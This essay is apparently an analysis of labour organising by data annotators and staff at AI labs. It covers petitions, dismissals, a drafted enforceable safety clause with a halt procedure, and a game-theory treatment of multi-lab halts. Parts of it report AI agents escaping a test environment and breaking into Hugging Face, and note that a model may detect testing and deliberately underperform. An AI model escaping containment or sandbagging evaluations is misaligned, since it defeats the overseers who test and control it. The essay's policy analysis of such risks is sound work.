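**Workers often don't know whom or what the work is for.** Employers had not explained the purpose of the labelling to any of the moderators UNI spoke to. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* reports that Kenyan annotators on the Remotasks platform didn't know it belonged to the vendor Scale AI.

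An annotator who accepts an image-labelling project without knowing its purpose also can't predict whether she will see street signs or corpses. Kinyua has described receiving images of blood and sexual violence without warning. Annotators who don't know the client can't tell which company to pressure, or whether people at another vendor are labelling the same material and might join them.

### Could annotators refuse to help build a weapon?

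The campaigns in Nairobi, İzmir, London and Berlin were about jobs, pay, health and the right to organise. None involved refusing to produce data for a weapons system.

Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that Google's staff protested against in 2018, shows how hard it would be for annotators to organise an objection to how their work is used. Google obtained some of the labelling of aerial images for the project through a crowdsourcing company called Figure Eight. The Intercept reported in 2019 that these workers earned as little as $1 an hour and could not have known from their tasks that they were helping a military drone project. They might have objected, as Google's engineers did, but they didn't know enough about the project to do so.

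Bob Fulton could refuse to pass the Chilean engines because the paperwork named their owner. An annotator who draws boxes around lorries can't tell from the task whether it will help train a delivery robot, a traffic camera or a missile. Even the vendor may not know if its client is another vendor.

Even if annotators knew a task's purpose, a refusal would succeed only if it included most of the people capable of doing the task, across several vendors and probably several countries. Platforms commonly send the same image to several people and compare their answers, so they can replace a missing annotator almost immediately. Specialists would have a better chance. If only two hundred available people could interpret a certain type of radar image, and most of them refused, the developer might face months of delay unless soldiers or its own engineers could do the labelling.

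Annotators who work on general models could not target a refusal as precisely. An annotator who marks the clearer of two answers about cooking helps to improve a model that a lab may later license to an army as well as to schools and hospitals. She can't withhold her work from the army alone, so she would have to stop working for the lab altogether.

People can also lose their jobs for openly opposing military work, even when they have unusually strong legal protection. *Arbeitskampf in Berlin* (Wahmkow, July 2026) describes how an IT company dismissed a works council member who had campaigned against its cooperation with the American military. German law lets employers dismiss works council members only for serious reasons, while annotators on platforms have no comparable protection.

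As a first step towards refusing work, annotators and moderators would need the right to know a task's client and purpose before accepting it, and to decline it without losing other work. Vendors could grant this fairly easily for ordinary projects. They would resist most on military projects, where the customer may require secrecy.

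## What has pressure from lab staff achieved without a contract?

In 2018, Google's engineers got the company to leave Project Maven, though they had no union contract and did not strike. They knew what the project was for, unlike the people who labelled its drone images. Staff at AI companies have used petitions, protests, open letters and resignations many times since, and several companies have changed course afterwards. It is often hard to tell whether the staff were the reason.

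### Project Maven and its reversal

Under a contract with the Pentagon, Google supplied software that helped analyse drone footage. Roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against the contract and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. Days later it published AI principles in which it promised not to build weapons.

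Staff pressure is the best explanation for this retreat, because Google had wanted the work and no accident or new law had made it less attractive. But the company gave up little. It did not depend on military customers, and the contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, though some executives hoped it would lead to much more.

The protest changed who supplied the software but did not stop the military from getting it. Palantir, a data analysis company that works closely with the armed forces, took over much of the work, and in 2024 the Army awarded it a Maven contract worth up to $480 million.

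Google's weapons pledge was a written obligation listing what the company "will not" do, so it met the first test of a binding limit. It failed the second and third tests, because nobody outside management could enforce it and breaking it carried no penalty. Google removed the pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for leadership in AI. By the end of that year, all defence personnel had access to Google's Gemini chatbot through a Pentagon platform.

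### The dismissals over Project Nimbus

In April 2024 Google employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and California over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees that week and more the following week, and the organisers put the total at about 50. Google said the dismissed employees had disrupted its offices and stopped colleagues from working, but the organisers said some had only been bystanders.

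The Nimbus contract continued. The dismissals don't show that Google would punish every kind of protest, since it might have tolerated another petition. They also publicised the contract, which Google can't have wanted. Sofia Liguori, who later helped organise the campaign at DeepMind, first learned about Nimbus from news of the dismissals, according to HR NEWS.

### A right to warn

In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter about their freedom to speak, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Rodríguez, 2024). They came from OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency*. In the letter, they argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were insufficient because those laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks from AI were not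 yet regulated.

They wanted companies to drop contract terms that forbade criticism, let staff report dangers anonymously, support a culture of open criticism, and not retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed.

OpenAI had already acted on the first demand. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that departing employees risked losing shares they had earned if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Within a week OpenAI began writing to former staff to release most of them from the promise. The press report probably had more effect than any organised pressure, although it depended on former employees' willingness to talk. In 2025 California wrote part of the demands for anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation into SB 53.

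### The Pentagon letters of 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from a deal because the company insisted on contractual guarantees against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. More than 900 Google employees publicly urged their company to support Anthropic's conditions, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*.

On 27 April more than 600 Google employees asked Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to refuse all classified military work. Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026) reported that the signatories included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents. The employees mainly argued that Google could not find out what the military did with its models on a secret network.

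The same day, Google signed a classified agreement that lets the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement also states that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told reporters that this wording has no legal weight. Google also agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

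The staff may have influenced the wording. Semafor's *Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that Google had put similar conditions into its proposal before the April letter, which therefore can't have produced them, though the February letter might have. But the staff had asked Google to refuse the work, and Google accepted it.

The 2026 letter had fewer than a sixth as many signatures as the 2018 one, from a workforce about twice as large. Google also had much more to lose by refusing. IBTimes UK, citing Reuters, reported that such deals were worth up to $200 million each. The Pentagon had also just labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Google could reasonably expect similar treatment if it refused.

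Private lobbying didn't work either. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner) describes how a former researcher there tried to stop the deal from inside, partly by appealing to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Dean signed a legal brief in support of Anthropic, and senior managers insisted that Google wouldn't give in, but Google signed the deal anyway. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director resigned over the military contracts in June. More resignations followed at DeepMind in the autumn, including that of Liguori, who said afterwards, "We should have gone on strike this year."

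Staff had more success at Anthropic, where executives already shared some of their objections. Curi reported that researchers there complicated the company's later efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

Google employees petitioned again in November, over a plan to cut schools off from Google's search engine if they turned off its AI tools. Mother Jones' *Google workers tell their employer not to punish schools* (2026) reported that managers had acknowledged the petition but not answered its demands. Three of the largest American school districts were discussing other search engines, which may worry Google more than the petition does.

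### From "Pacing the Frontier" to the pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, staff from several labs published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Business Today, *AI creators ask for slowdown*).

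This was an unusual kind of staff pressure because company leaders also signed. Fortune (2026) listed Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. The signatories addressed their request to the government, so no company had to act on it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) estimated that about 4 per cent of staff at the main labs had signed by 28 July, and a larger share of the best-known researchers. The total later passed 1,300 signatures.

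OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some of their training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, attributes the pauses partly to the letter. But the companies were also investigating break-ins by their own models, and learning that a test can turn into a cyberattack is a good reason to stop testing even if no employee complains. On 28 August OpenAI began training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model.

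Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September after three years working on training models, first at OpenAI. He urged other researchers to consider calling for different conditions. Workers at several labs then pressed their executives for a pause, according to a New York Times report republished by The Irish Times. At a staff meeting that week, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Altman agreed with him.

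The timing suggests that Coxon hurried the executives. He probably did not change their minds, since Amodei had signed the July statement and had been calling for regulation since before then. Coxon himself was reacting to the Hugging Face attack. He described a report on it by METR, an outside non-profit that assesses whether people could lose control of AI systems, as a shocking moment for him. The attack gave staff evidence that they had lacked when arguing over military work, and their public alarm then made it harder for executives to play down the attack.

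One result was a pledge to let outside evaluators work inside the labs. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that Altman made it on 12 September, following Anthropic. In October Anthropic announced a deal to give METR's staff "employee-like access", except to secrets such as its model designs. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Evaluators with this access can find problems and sometimes publish them, but they cannot stop a training run.

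OpenAI also paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models in the autumn. The pause was still in place when 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October. They wanted OpenAI to continue it until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). OpenAI had not given its staff or anyone else the power to decide when the pause would end.

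Labs had stronger political reasons for caution as the year went on. Senators from both parties called for investigations in September. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, claiming it had endangered the public by testing models without adequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The lawsuit came too late to explain the September pledges, but it makes anything OpenAI has done since harder to credit to staff pressure.

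### Money and state laws

The best evidence of staff influence in 2026 is a cancelled political donation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that supports the AI industry, after some of the company's researchers had openly criticised the group. No security incident gave him a direct reason to withdraw the money, though the public backlash against AI may have made the donation look unwise, and he is still free to make it later.

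OpenAI also supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. Employees told Curi that they had helped to turn the company away from resisting regulation. OpenAI's spokesperson said that its positions ultimately depended on what it saw in its own technology. Curi's sources gave another explanation, that companies had come to expect some regulation and wanted to shape it. All three explanations could be true, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed without access to the company's internal discussions.

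Staff have tried to make this influence less dependent on the news. Two days after Coxon resigned, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". By November it was supporting employees who wanted to organise and studying ways to do it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*. The coalition does not bargain for anyone, and no company appears to have promised it anything.

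### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack.

The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI looked for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist. A week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

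OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on sensitive information, and that it did not fire them for raising concerns. Its research leaders wrote that the breach went beyond what the three had described, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company later referred to a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, but did not publish details.

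The researchers deny giving confidential information to outsiders and say they received no written explanation. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his campaign to keep AI systems' reasoning visible to the people who monitor them. Balesni had made a similar proposal inside the company and says he had permission to discuss it with Greenblatt.

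OpenAI's explanation for Wang's dismissal is particularly unclear. Wang says managers told her they were firing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not a problem.

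There is also evidence for OpenAI's side. A company may have good reason to keep discussions of its designs off unapproved apps, and OpenAI had tolerated public criticism from the same people. On 10 September, Balesni wrote in a post naming his employer that AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill everyone. The next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he was allowed to say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. Both kept their jobs for another three weeks.

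Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. The disappearing messages can't settle the matter, because they are equally consistent with a leak and with ordinary caution. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared and why it was a reason to fire them. Until OpenAI produces evidence, both its accusation and the claim that the accusation was a pretext remain unproven.

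Whatever the reason for the firings, they may discourage other employees. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but the fear would be understandable, and it would make embedded evaluators less useful because they rely on staff to tell them where to look. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi reports that the three asked for clear rules on working with outside safety groups in their letter to OpenAI's leaders.

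The House Democrats also cited a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees told executives the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If the report is accurate, staff identified the danger correctly but could not get the company to act until the damage was public.

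### How long did the concessions last?

| Demand | Company response | Does it pass the four tests? | How long did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave Project Maven (2018) | Google let the contract expire and promised not to build weapons | Only the first | The pledge lasted until February 2025 |
| Cancel Project Nimbus (2024) | Google dismissed protesters | No limit to test | Never began |
| Let staff warn about risks (2024) | OpenAI released most former staff from a ban on criticism; California later passed a law | The law does, for the staff it covers | The law took effect in January 2026 |
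| Refuse classified military work (2026) | Google signed the contract | No limit to test | Never began |
| Stop funding an industry political group (2026) | Brockman cancelled a donation | None | Since September 2026 |
| Pause development (2026) | OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work | None | A few weeks at first; OpenAI's later pause was still in place in late October |
| Keep the pledge on outside evaluators (2026) | Anthropic signed a deal with METR; OpenAI ran a pilot | At most the first | Since October 2026 |
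| Support state regulation (2026) | OpenAI backed two bills | Support does not; a law could | Depends on legislators |

Informal pressure has changed some companies' decisions, mostly where the change required little sacrifice or executives already half agreed. It has rarely stopped companies from reversing those decisions later. Google's weapons pledge lasted more than six years, longer than most collective agreements, so an unenforceable promise isn't worthless. But Google dropped the pledge when it no longer wanted it, whereas a union contract holds for its full term even if the employer regrets it in the first month.

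SB 53 is the best counter-example. Its protections for staff closely resemble what the "Right to Warn" signatories demanded fifteen months earlier, and no lab can cancel them by editing a policy. Staff can't claim all the credit, because a California bill introduced before their letter already contained similar protections, and outside campaigners also worked for the law. The law is also narrower than their demands, and a warning made under it does not oblige the company to stop the work. A law on independent audits could put more direct pressure on the work, so OpenAI's support for the California audit bill may be more valuable than a pause of a few weeks.

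## What would an enforceable safety clause at an AI lab need?

No frontier AI lab appears to have signed a collective agreement that limits what it may train or release. But film studios, port operators and a news publisher have signed agreements that restrict their use of AI and automation, and one union has taken a company to arbitration over a breach. Those contracts already contain much of what a lab's staff would need for an enforceable safety clause.

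### Writers: making AI scripts cost as much as human ones

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents film and television writers, struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. The agreement that ended the strike still lets studios generate scripts with AI, but it removes much of the saving. According to the clauses reprinted in *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023), a studio that gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay to fix must pay her at least the minimum for writing a screenplay, rather than the lower rate for a rewrite. The studio must also tell her that the material came from AI, and it can't require her to write with a program such as ChatGPT. If the Guild asks, each studio must meet with it at least twice a year to discuss the studio's current and planned uses of AI.

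The next agreement, which runs until May 2030, kept these terms and added a notice requirement. A studio that sells an outside company a licence to train a commercial AI system on writers' scripts must notify the Guild in writing and discuss the licence if asked (WGA, 2026). The Guild cannot veto the licence, and a studio does not have to give notice if it trains its own system or licenses the scripts to an affiliate.

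The Writers Guild of America (WGA) contract names in advance the arbitrators who decide disputes, and the natural remedy is the pay that the writer should have received. The Guild's magazine, Written By, reported that the union had met with every major studio and had seen no evidence that they were using AI to generate written material. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, updated in November 2026, lists court briefs, letters and support for bills among the union's recent actions, but no arbitration. The studios may be complying, but breaches would also be hard to detect, since a producer could retype an AI draft without disclosing it.

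### Dockworkers: notice before the employer buys

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas. After a three-day strike in October 2024, it won a contract that runs until September 2030. The *Master Contract*, published by the employers' alliance USMX, bans equipment and terminals that are "devoid of human interaction", as well as remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which move containers between ship and quay.

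Other new technology must go through a fixed procedure before the employer can buy it. The employer writes to the union, and the two sides have 120 days to agree locally on staffing and job protection. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the dispute. If the committee fails too, the dispute goes within another 30 days to one of two named arbitrators, who must rule within 30 days of the end of the hearing. An employer that can't reach agreement may therefore wait about seven months, plus the length of the hearing. The two chairmen of the joint committee can exempt minor changes that don't affect jobs.

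The union can also demand that an outside auditor chosen by both sides audit equipment already in use. If the audit finds a violation, the operator must pay $10,000 a day into a fund that supplements dockworkers' wages. If the operator refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labour.

Employers also gained more leeway to modernise, according to a report cited in The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6 Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology*. For example, they can install cranes that stack containers semi-automatically if each has a human operator while the terminal is serving ships and trucks at once.

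The union has sometimes acted without relying on arbitrators. In June 2024, under the previous contract, it called off negotiations because a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was processing lorries through an automated gate without its members. The union had evidence because dockworkers could see the gate, and leverage because the contract was about to expire.

On the Pacific coast, a different union's contract gives employers the opposite right by forbidding the union to interfere with "labor-saving devices". The *Technology Automation Fact Sheet* (2025) from PMA, the employers' association there, reports that the coast's arbitrator has upheld these provisions. Arbitration therefore protects workers only as far as the contract clause does.

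### Politico: two products shut down

The most useful precedent is the contract that journalists at the news publisher Politico ratified in 2024. It requires management to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that significantly affect the journalists' jobs or could lead to layoffs. Under the contract, AI used in newsgathering must also meet Politico's own ethical standards and have human oversight.

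In August 2024 Politico published AI-written summaries of the Democratic convention on its homepage, and used the feature again for the vice-presidential debate that autumn. It also launched Report-Builder, which wrote policy reports for subscribers from its journalists' work. The union filed grievances in August 2024 and eventually went to arbitration. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the arbitrator ruled that both products broke the contract. Management had given no proper notice, had not bargained and had published the output without human editing. The summaries contained uncorrected factual errors, and the reports contained what he called "glaring errors".

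The ruling came on 26 November 2025, about fifteen months after the first grievances. The two sides then spent months negotiating a remedy. NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026) reported that Politico would close Report-Builder and not revive the summaries. Both accounts come from the winning union, but it is clear enough that the company gave up two AI products after an outsider ruled against it.

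The employer could use them before the arbitrator ruled. By then, the convention and the debate were long over, and subscribers could still order reports. At a port, by contrast, the employer has to wait for the procedure to finish before it buys the equipment, so delay hurts the employer rather than the union.

### When the employer builds the technology

These contracts cover tools that help a company make something else. A port operator can still unload ships without a fully automated crane, but a lab that can't continue a training run loses its next product. The lab will therefore resist harder and have more to gain by breaking the rule.

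A breach is also harder to see at an AI lab. Workers at the terminal in Mobile could notice the automated gate, and anyone could read Politico's homepage. At a lab, perhaps a dozen people know that a model has scored badly on a test for dangerous abilities, and a training run looks the same from outside whether or not the contract permits it to continue.

Remedies from other industries don't suit AI labs well either. A studio can pay a writer what it owes her, and Politico could switch off its AI tools, but no arbitrator can retrieve a model's weights after thieves copy them. A timetable like the dockworkers' would also be far too slow, because a lab could finish training a model within seven months.

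Finally, negotiators at a lab would have to write a rule about abilities that no model yet has, whereas negotiators at a port knew what a crane without an operator was. Experts also disagree about which of these future abilities would be dangerous.

### Drafting the clause

The draft below covers one danger, a model good enough at hacking to be worth stealing or to cause serious damage if it escapes. The numbers are invented. Other dangers would need their own tests and protections.

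1. Every 30 days during training, an outside tester gives the model 200 hidden hacking tasks. The clause applies if the model completes 80 or more, or if the company misses a test.
2. The tester sends the result to management and to an elected staff safety committee of six at the same time. The committee may read the test records and the security plan.
3. Any employee may decline to work on a model that has crossed the threshold, without losing pay, position or shares she has yet to earn.
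4. Four members of the committee may order a halt if the company has not completed five listed security measures.
5. Within four hours of the order, the company saves a copy of the model and stops training or using it, or any model derived from it, except for tests that the arbitrators order.
6. Three arbitrators, whom the two sides have already chosen, open a hearing within 24 hours and rule within five days. They decide whether the model crossed the threshold and whether the five measures are in place.
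7. If the company defies a halt, it deletes whatever it trained in breach and pays $60 million a day into an independent fund for safety research. The union may strike until the company complies.
8. The committee and the arbitrators read confidential records on company premises. Other staff learn only whether a halt is in force.

In the United States, a lab could lawfully refuse to discuss most of these terms, but an arbitrator could enforce them once the lab had signed. A British agreement would also have to state that it was a legal contract.

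The test that triggers the clause needs many tasks because luck affects the result of a short test too much. Suppose a model would complete 45 per cent of such tasks in the long run, and each result is independent of the others. On a test of 20 tasks with a threshold of 8, it would score below the threshold about 25 per cent of the time. A lab that ran the test four times and reported only the lowest score would avoid triggering the clause about 69 per cent of the time. With 200 tasks and a threshold of 80, the model would score below the threshold on a single run only about 7 per cent of the time. The lab could still raise its chance of a low score by repeating the test, so the first result has to be the one that counts.

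A lab might also avoid a bad result by not testing. The dockworkers' contract has a good rule for this kind of delay. If a local committee doesn't hear a grievance within 30 days and nobody has agreed to extend the deadline, the side that filed it wins. The draft likewise treats a missed test as a crossed threshold.

Even a well-run test can miss a danger it was not designed to measure, and a model may detect that it is being tested and deliberately underperform. A high score is a reason to stop and check the protections, but it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous.

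The committee can order a halt but can't decide how long it lasts. This limit makes the power easier to defend to management. It may also help the six members keep their legal protection as employees, because only being able to refer a question to arbitrators looks less like management than approving releases does. The clause should protect members from lawsuits over a halt they ordered in good faith and let the arbitrators remove anyone who abuses the power, as coal contracts do for mine safety committees.

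The agreement also has to exempt the halt from any promise not to strike. The dockworkers' contract has a similar exception, which lets the union refuse to serve an employer that defies a final decision of the joint grievance committees.

A lab could try to avoid the halt by moving the work to a sister company. The dockworkers faced a similar problem when shipping companies were selling container trailers to firms outside the contract. USMX members must now make a buyer promise to keep using ILA mechanics and accept that a court may enforce that promise. A lab could likewise promise not to transfer a model to anyone who had not accepted the clause. The agreement should also keep the clause in force after the agreement expires, until the two sides replace it. Otherwise an American lab could probably drop the clause on the day of expiry.

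**The penalty.** A fine deters a breach if the chance of having to pay it, multiplied by its size, exceeds the gain:

p × F > g

Here p is the chance that the union detects and proves the breach, F is the fine per day, and g is what the company gains from each day of forbidden training. If g is $20 million, the daily cost of delay at the invented lab discussed earlier, and p is one half, F has to exceed $40 million. The draft's $60 million is enough if p is above one third. The dockworkers' $10,000 would equal one two-thousandth of the daily gain.

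This is the least legally certain part of the draft. American courts can refuse to enforce a sum fixed by contract if it looks like a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of loss, and staff might lose very little from an extra week of training. Deleting the forbidden work is easier to justify because it takes back what the company gained without punishing anyone. With deletion alone, though, the company would still have an incentive to cheat if it didn't expect to be caught, so staff would want both deletion and a payment. Sending the money to an independent fund at least removes the suspicion that staff called a halt to get paid.

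### Day 0 to day 29

A hypothetical lab has signed this agreement and is training its next model. On day 0, the model completes 93 of the 200 tasks, and three of the five security measures are ready. Management thinks the other two will take four weeks and wants to keep training in the meantime because it expects a competitor to release a strong model soon.

That evening a fault interrupts the run, and the engineer on duty refuses to restart it. Her manager moves her to another project on the same pay and asks a colleague, who restarts the run within the hour. Her refusal has kept her out of the work without slowing the model's development.

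The committee meets on the morning of day 1. One member thinks the tasks are too easy to show anything, and another thinks a theft within four weeks is unlikely. The other four vote to halt. By the afternoon the company has saved a copy of the model, stopped the run and moved some of its chips to other experiments.

The hearing opens on day 2. Management argues that some of the tasks had leaked into the training data, so the model may have memorised the answers. The objection is reasonable, and the tester has kept a second set of tasks in case someone raised it. The arbitrators order a new test overnight on an isolated system. The model completes 86 tasks. If it had completed 71, the arbitrators would have ended the halt, and the false alarm would have delayed the lab by about three days.

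Management also argues that the two missing measures add little protection. The arbitrators decline to consider this, because the company agreed to all five when it signed. On day 4 they order the halt to continue until an outside security auditor confirms that the work is finished.

The chief executive now considers ignoring them. Each day of training would be worth $20 million to the company. But its lawyers expect the union to notice within hours, since the engineers who run the chips belong to it. The company would then owe $60 million a day, have to delete the results, and probably face a court order and a strike. The company decides to finish the security work instead.

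On day 29 the auditor approves the last measure, and training resumes from the saved copy. The 28-day halt has cost the company at most $560 million, and less if it put the chips to good use elsewhere.

The outcome would have been different without any one of the eight elements:

| Missing element | What would probably happen |
|---|---|
| Trigger that outsiders can check | The two sides argue over whether the model is "dangerous", and the arbitrators have no agreed standard |
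| Right to information | The committee hears about the score by rumour, perhaps after training has finished |
| Individual right to refuse | The engineer restarts the run or risks her job |
| Collective stop-work right | Her colleague restarts the run, and nobody can stop him |
| Quick, competent arbitrators | The halt lasts for months over a false alarm, or ends because the arbitrators don't understand the test |
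| Interim halt | Training continues during the case, and if it takes as long as Politico's, the ruling concerns an obsolete model |
| Remedy larger than the gain | At $10,000 a day, the company pays $280,000 to avoid a delay that costs up to $560 million |
| Rules for confidential material | Management withholds the records on security grounds, or a committee member leaks them |

The clause can also fail with every element in place. The overnight test was risky, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed, and a thief could have copied the weights on the evening of day 0, before the committee met. Staff could ask for an automatic halt when the model crosses the threshold, but then every false alarm would stop the run before anyone had looked at the evidence.

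### Can an arbitrator judge an AI model?

Few labour arbitrators know how to evaluate a model, but the arbitrator in the Politico case did not need AI expertise because he compared the company's output with its own editorial standards, which the contract had made binding. A lab's agreement could likewise make the lab's published safety measures binding. The draft limits arbitrators to two questions, both of which they can answer from documents.

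Arbitrators would still need technical help, at least to assess a claim like the one about leaked tasks. The panel could consist of an experienced labour arbitrator and two technical members, one chosen by each side. The dockworkers' contract also provides a precedent for fast rulings. In urgent cases, it requires a hearing within 24 hours of notice and a short ruling at the end of the hearing, with fuller reasons up to 30 days later.

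Finding independent arbitrators may be harder than finding knowledgeable ones. Many experts in dangerous-capability testing have worked for a lab, hold shares in one or hope to be hired by one. If the two technical members always support the side that chose them, the labour arbitrator decides alone. Narrow questions also have a drawback, because the arbitrators would have to approve five measures that met the written standard even if they thought them useless.

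### Would disclosure help thieves?

Labs have good reasons to restrict information about a model's weaknesses and their own security, but a union can verify a fact without seeing all the data behind it. Streaming services keep their audience figures secret, yet they owe writers a bonus when enough subscribers watch a programme. Under the agreement published by WGA (2023), if the Guild disputes whether a programme has qualified, an auditor chosen by both sides checks the figures and answers only yes or no. The auditor signs a confidentiality agreement that the streaming service has approved. Separately, no more than six people at the Guild may see detailed viewing data, and they can share only industry-wide summaries with members.

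The draft adapts both ideas. An auditor can confirm that the security measures are in place without describing them to the committee. Neither the committee nor the arbitrators need access to the weights. The six committee members already work at the lab, so the three arbitrators are the main new readers.

The halt itself would be harder to hide, because hundreds of engineers would notice that a large training run had stopped, and some would guess why. If the news spread, thieves would learn that the lab had a valuable model and unfinished security. The company could reduce this risk by moving the saved copy of the model to offline storage during the halt, which it could not do while training continued.

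Staff also need rules on whom they may talk to. OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it fired was partly about contact with outside safety groups, and a written list of permitted contacts would make such a dispute easier to settle. The list could not lawfully stop an employee from making a protected report to the authorities.

### Why would management sign?

Management might well refuse such a clause. The Hollywood studios at first would not discuss AI protections, according to a Guild official quoted by Written By, and agreed to some only after a strike of nearly five months. They accepted rules about pay, credit and disclosure but kept the right to use the technology. Jackson Lewis (2026), a law firm that represents employers, expects AI to remain a central issue in future bargaining, but nothing in Hollywood's contracts comes close to letting a union stop a company's main product.

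However, the clause costs the company money only if the model crosses the threshold before the protections are ready. The hypothetical researchers described earlier could cost the company $600 million by striking. If management expects one 28-day halt during the agreement, the clause would cost at most $560 million, slightly less than the strike. If management puts the chance of that halt at one in five, the expected cost falls to at most $112 million.

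Management can also lower that figure by finishing the security work early. Executives who are confident that protections will be in place on time should therefore see the clause as inexpensive, so staff could learn something from a refusal about how confident executives really are. A refusal would not prove bad faith, because executives may fear false alarms, or value their control of the company far more than these sums imply, as the managers of Lucas Aerospace did.

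If a lab would not accept the whole clause, staff could start with the parts that demand least of it: the test results, the right to refuse and a ruling by outsiders. A lab might sign that version fairly easily. But staff would then be in much the same position as Politico's journalists, who won their case after the company had already used the product.

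## Could organised staff hold several labs to one limit?

A lab that agreed to halt training whenever its model crossed a danger threshold could lose customers to a competitor that had not. Another company might then build a similarly dangerous model a few weeks later anyway. Management can refuse a limit for this reason, and Anthropic used much the same argument when it weakened its promise to pause.

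### Two labs, then three

Suppose labs A and B each have a model that has crossed the threshold, and each must decide whether to halt until its security work is finished. A halt costs a lab $100 million. A lab that halts alone also loses $450 million of business, of which $350 million goes to its rival. Every lab that continues raises each lab's expected loss from an accident by $150 million. These values are invented, and the results in the table are in millions of dollars.

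| | B halts | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | A −100, B −100 | A −700, B +200 |
| **A carries on** | A +200, B −700 | A −300, B −300 |

Labs A and B face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Both would rather halt together than carry on together, but whatever B does, A does better by carrying on. It gains $300 million by doing so if B halts, and $400 million if B doesn't. B is in the same position, so both carry on and each ends up $200 million worse off than if both had halted.

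Suppose A's staff threaten a strike that would cost A $350 million if A carried on. If B carries on, the threat is too small to make A halt, because A would lose $650 million by carrying on through the strike and $700 million by halting alone. If B's staff make the same threat and B halts, A halts too, because it would lose $150 million by carrying on and only $100 million by halting. A smaller threat can therefore work when staff at both labs make it.

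The strike threats work only if each company believes that the other will halt. If each expects the other to carry on, both may prefer to endure the strikes rather than halt. If the threatened loss were $600 million, company A would halt whatever company B did, but A would lose $700 million if B carried on.

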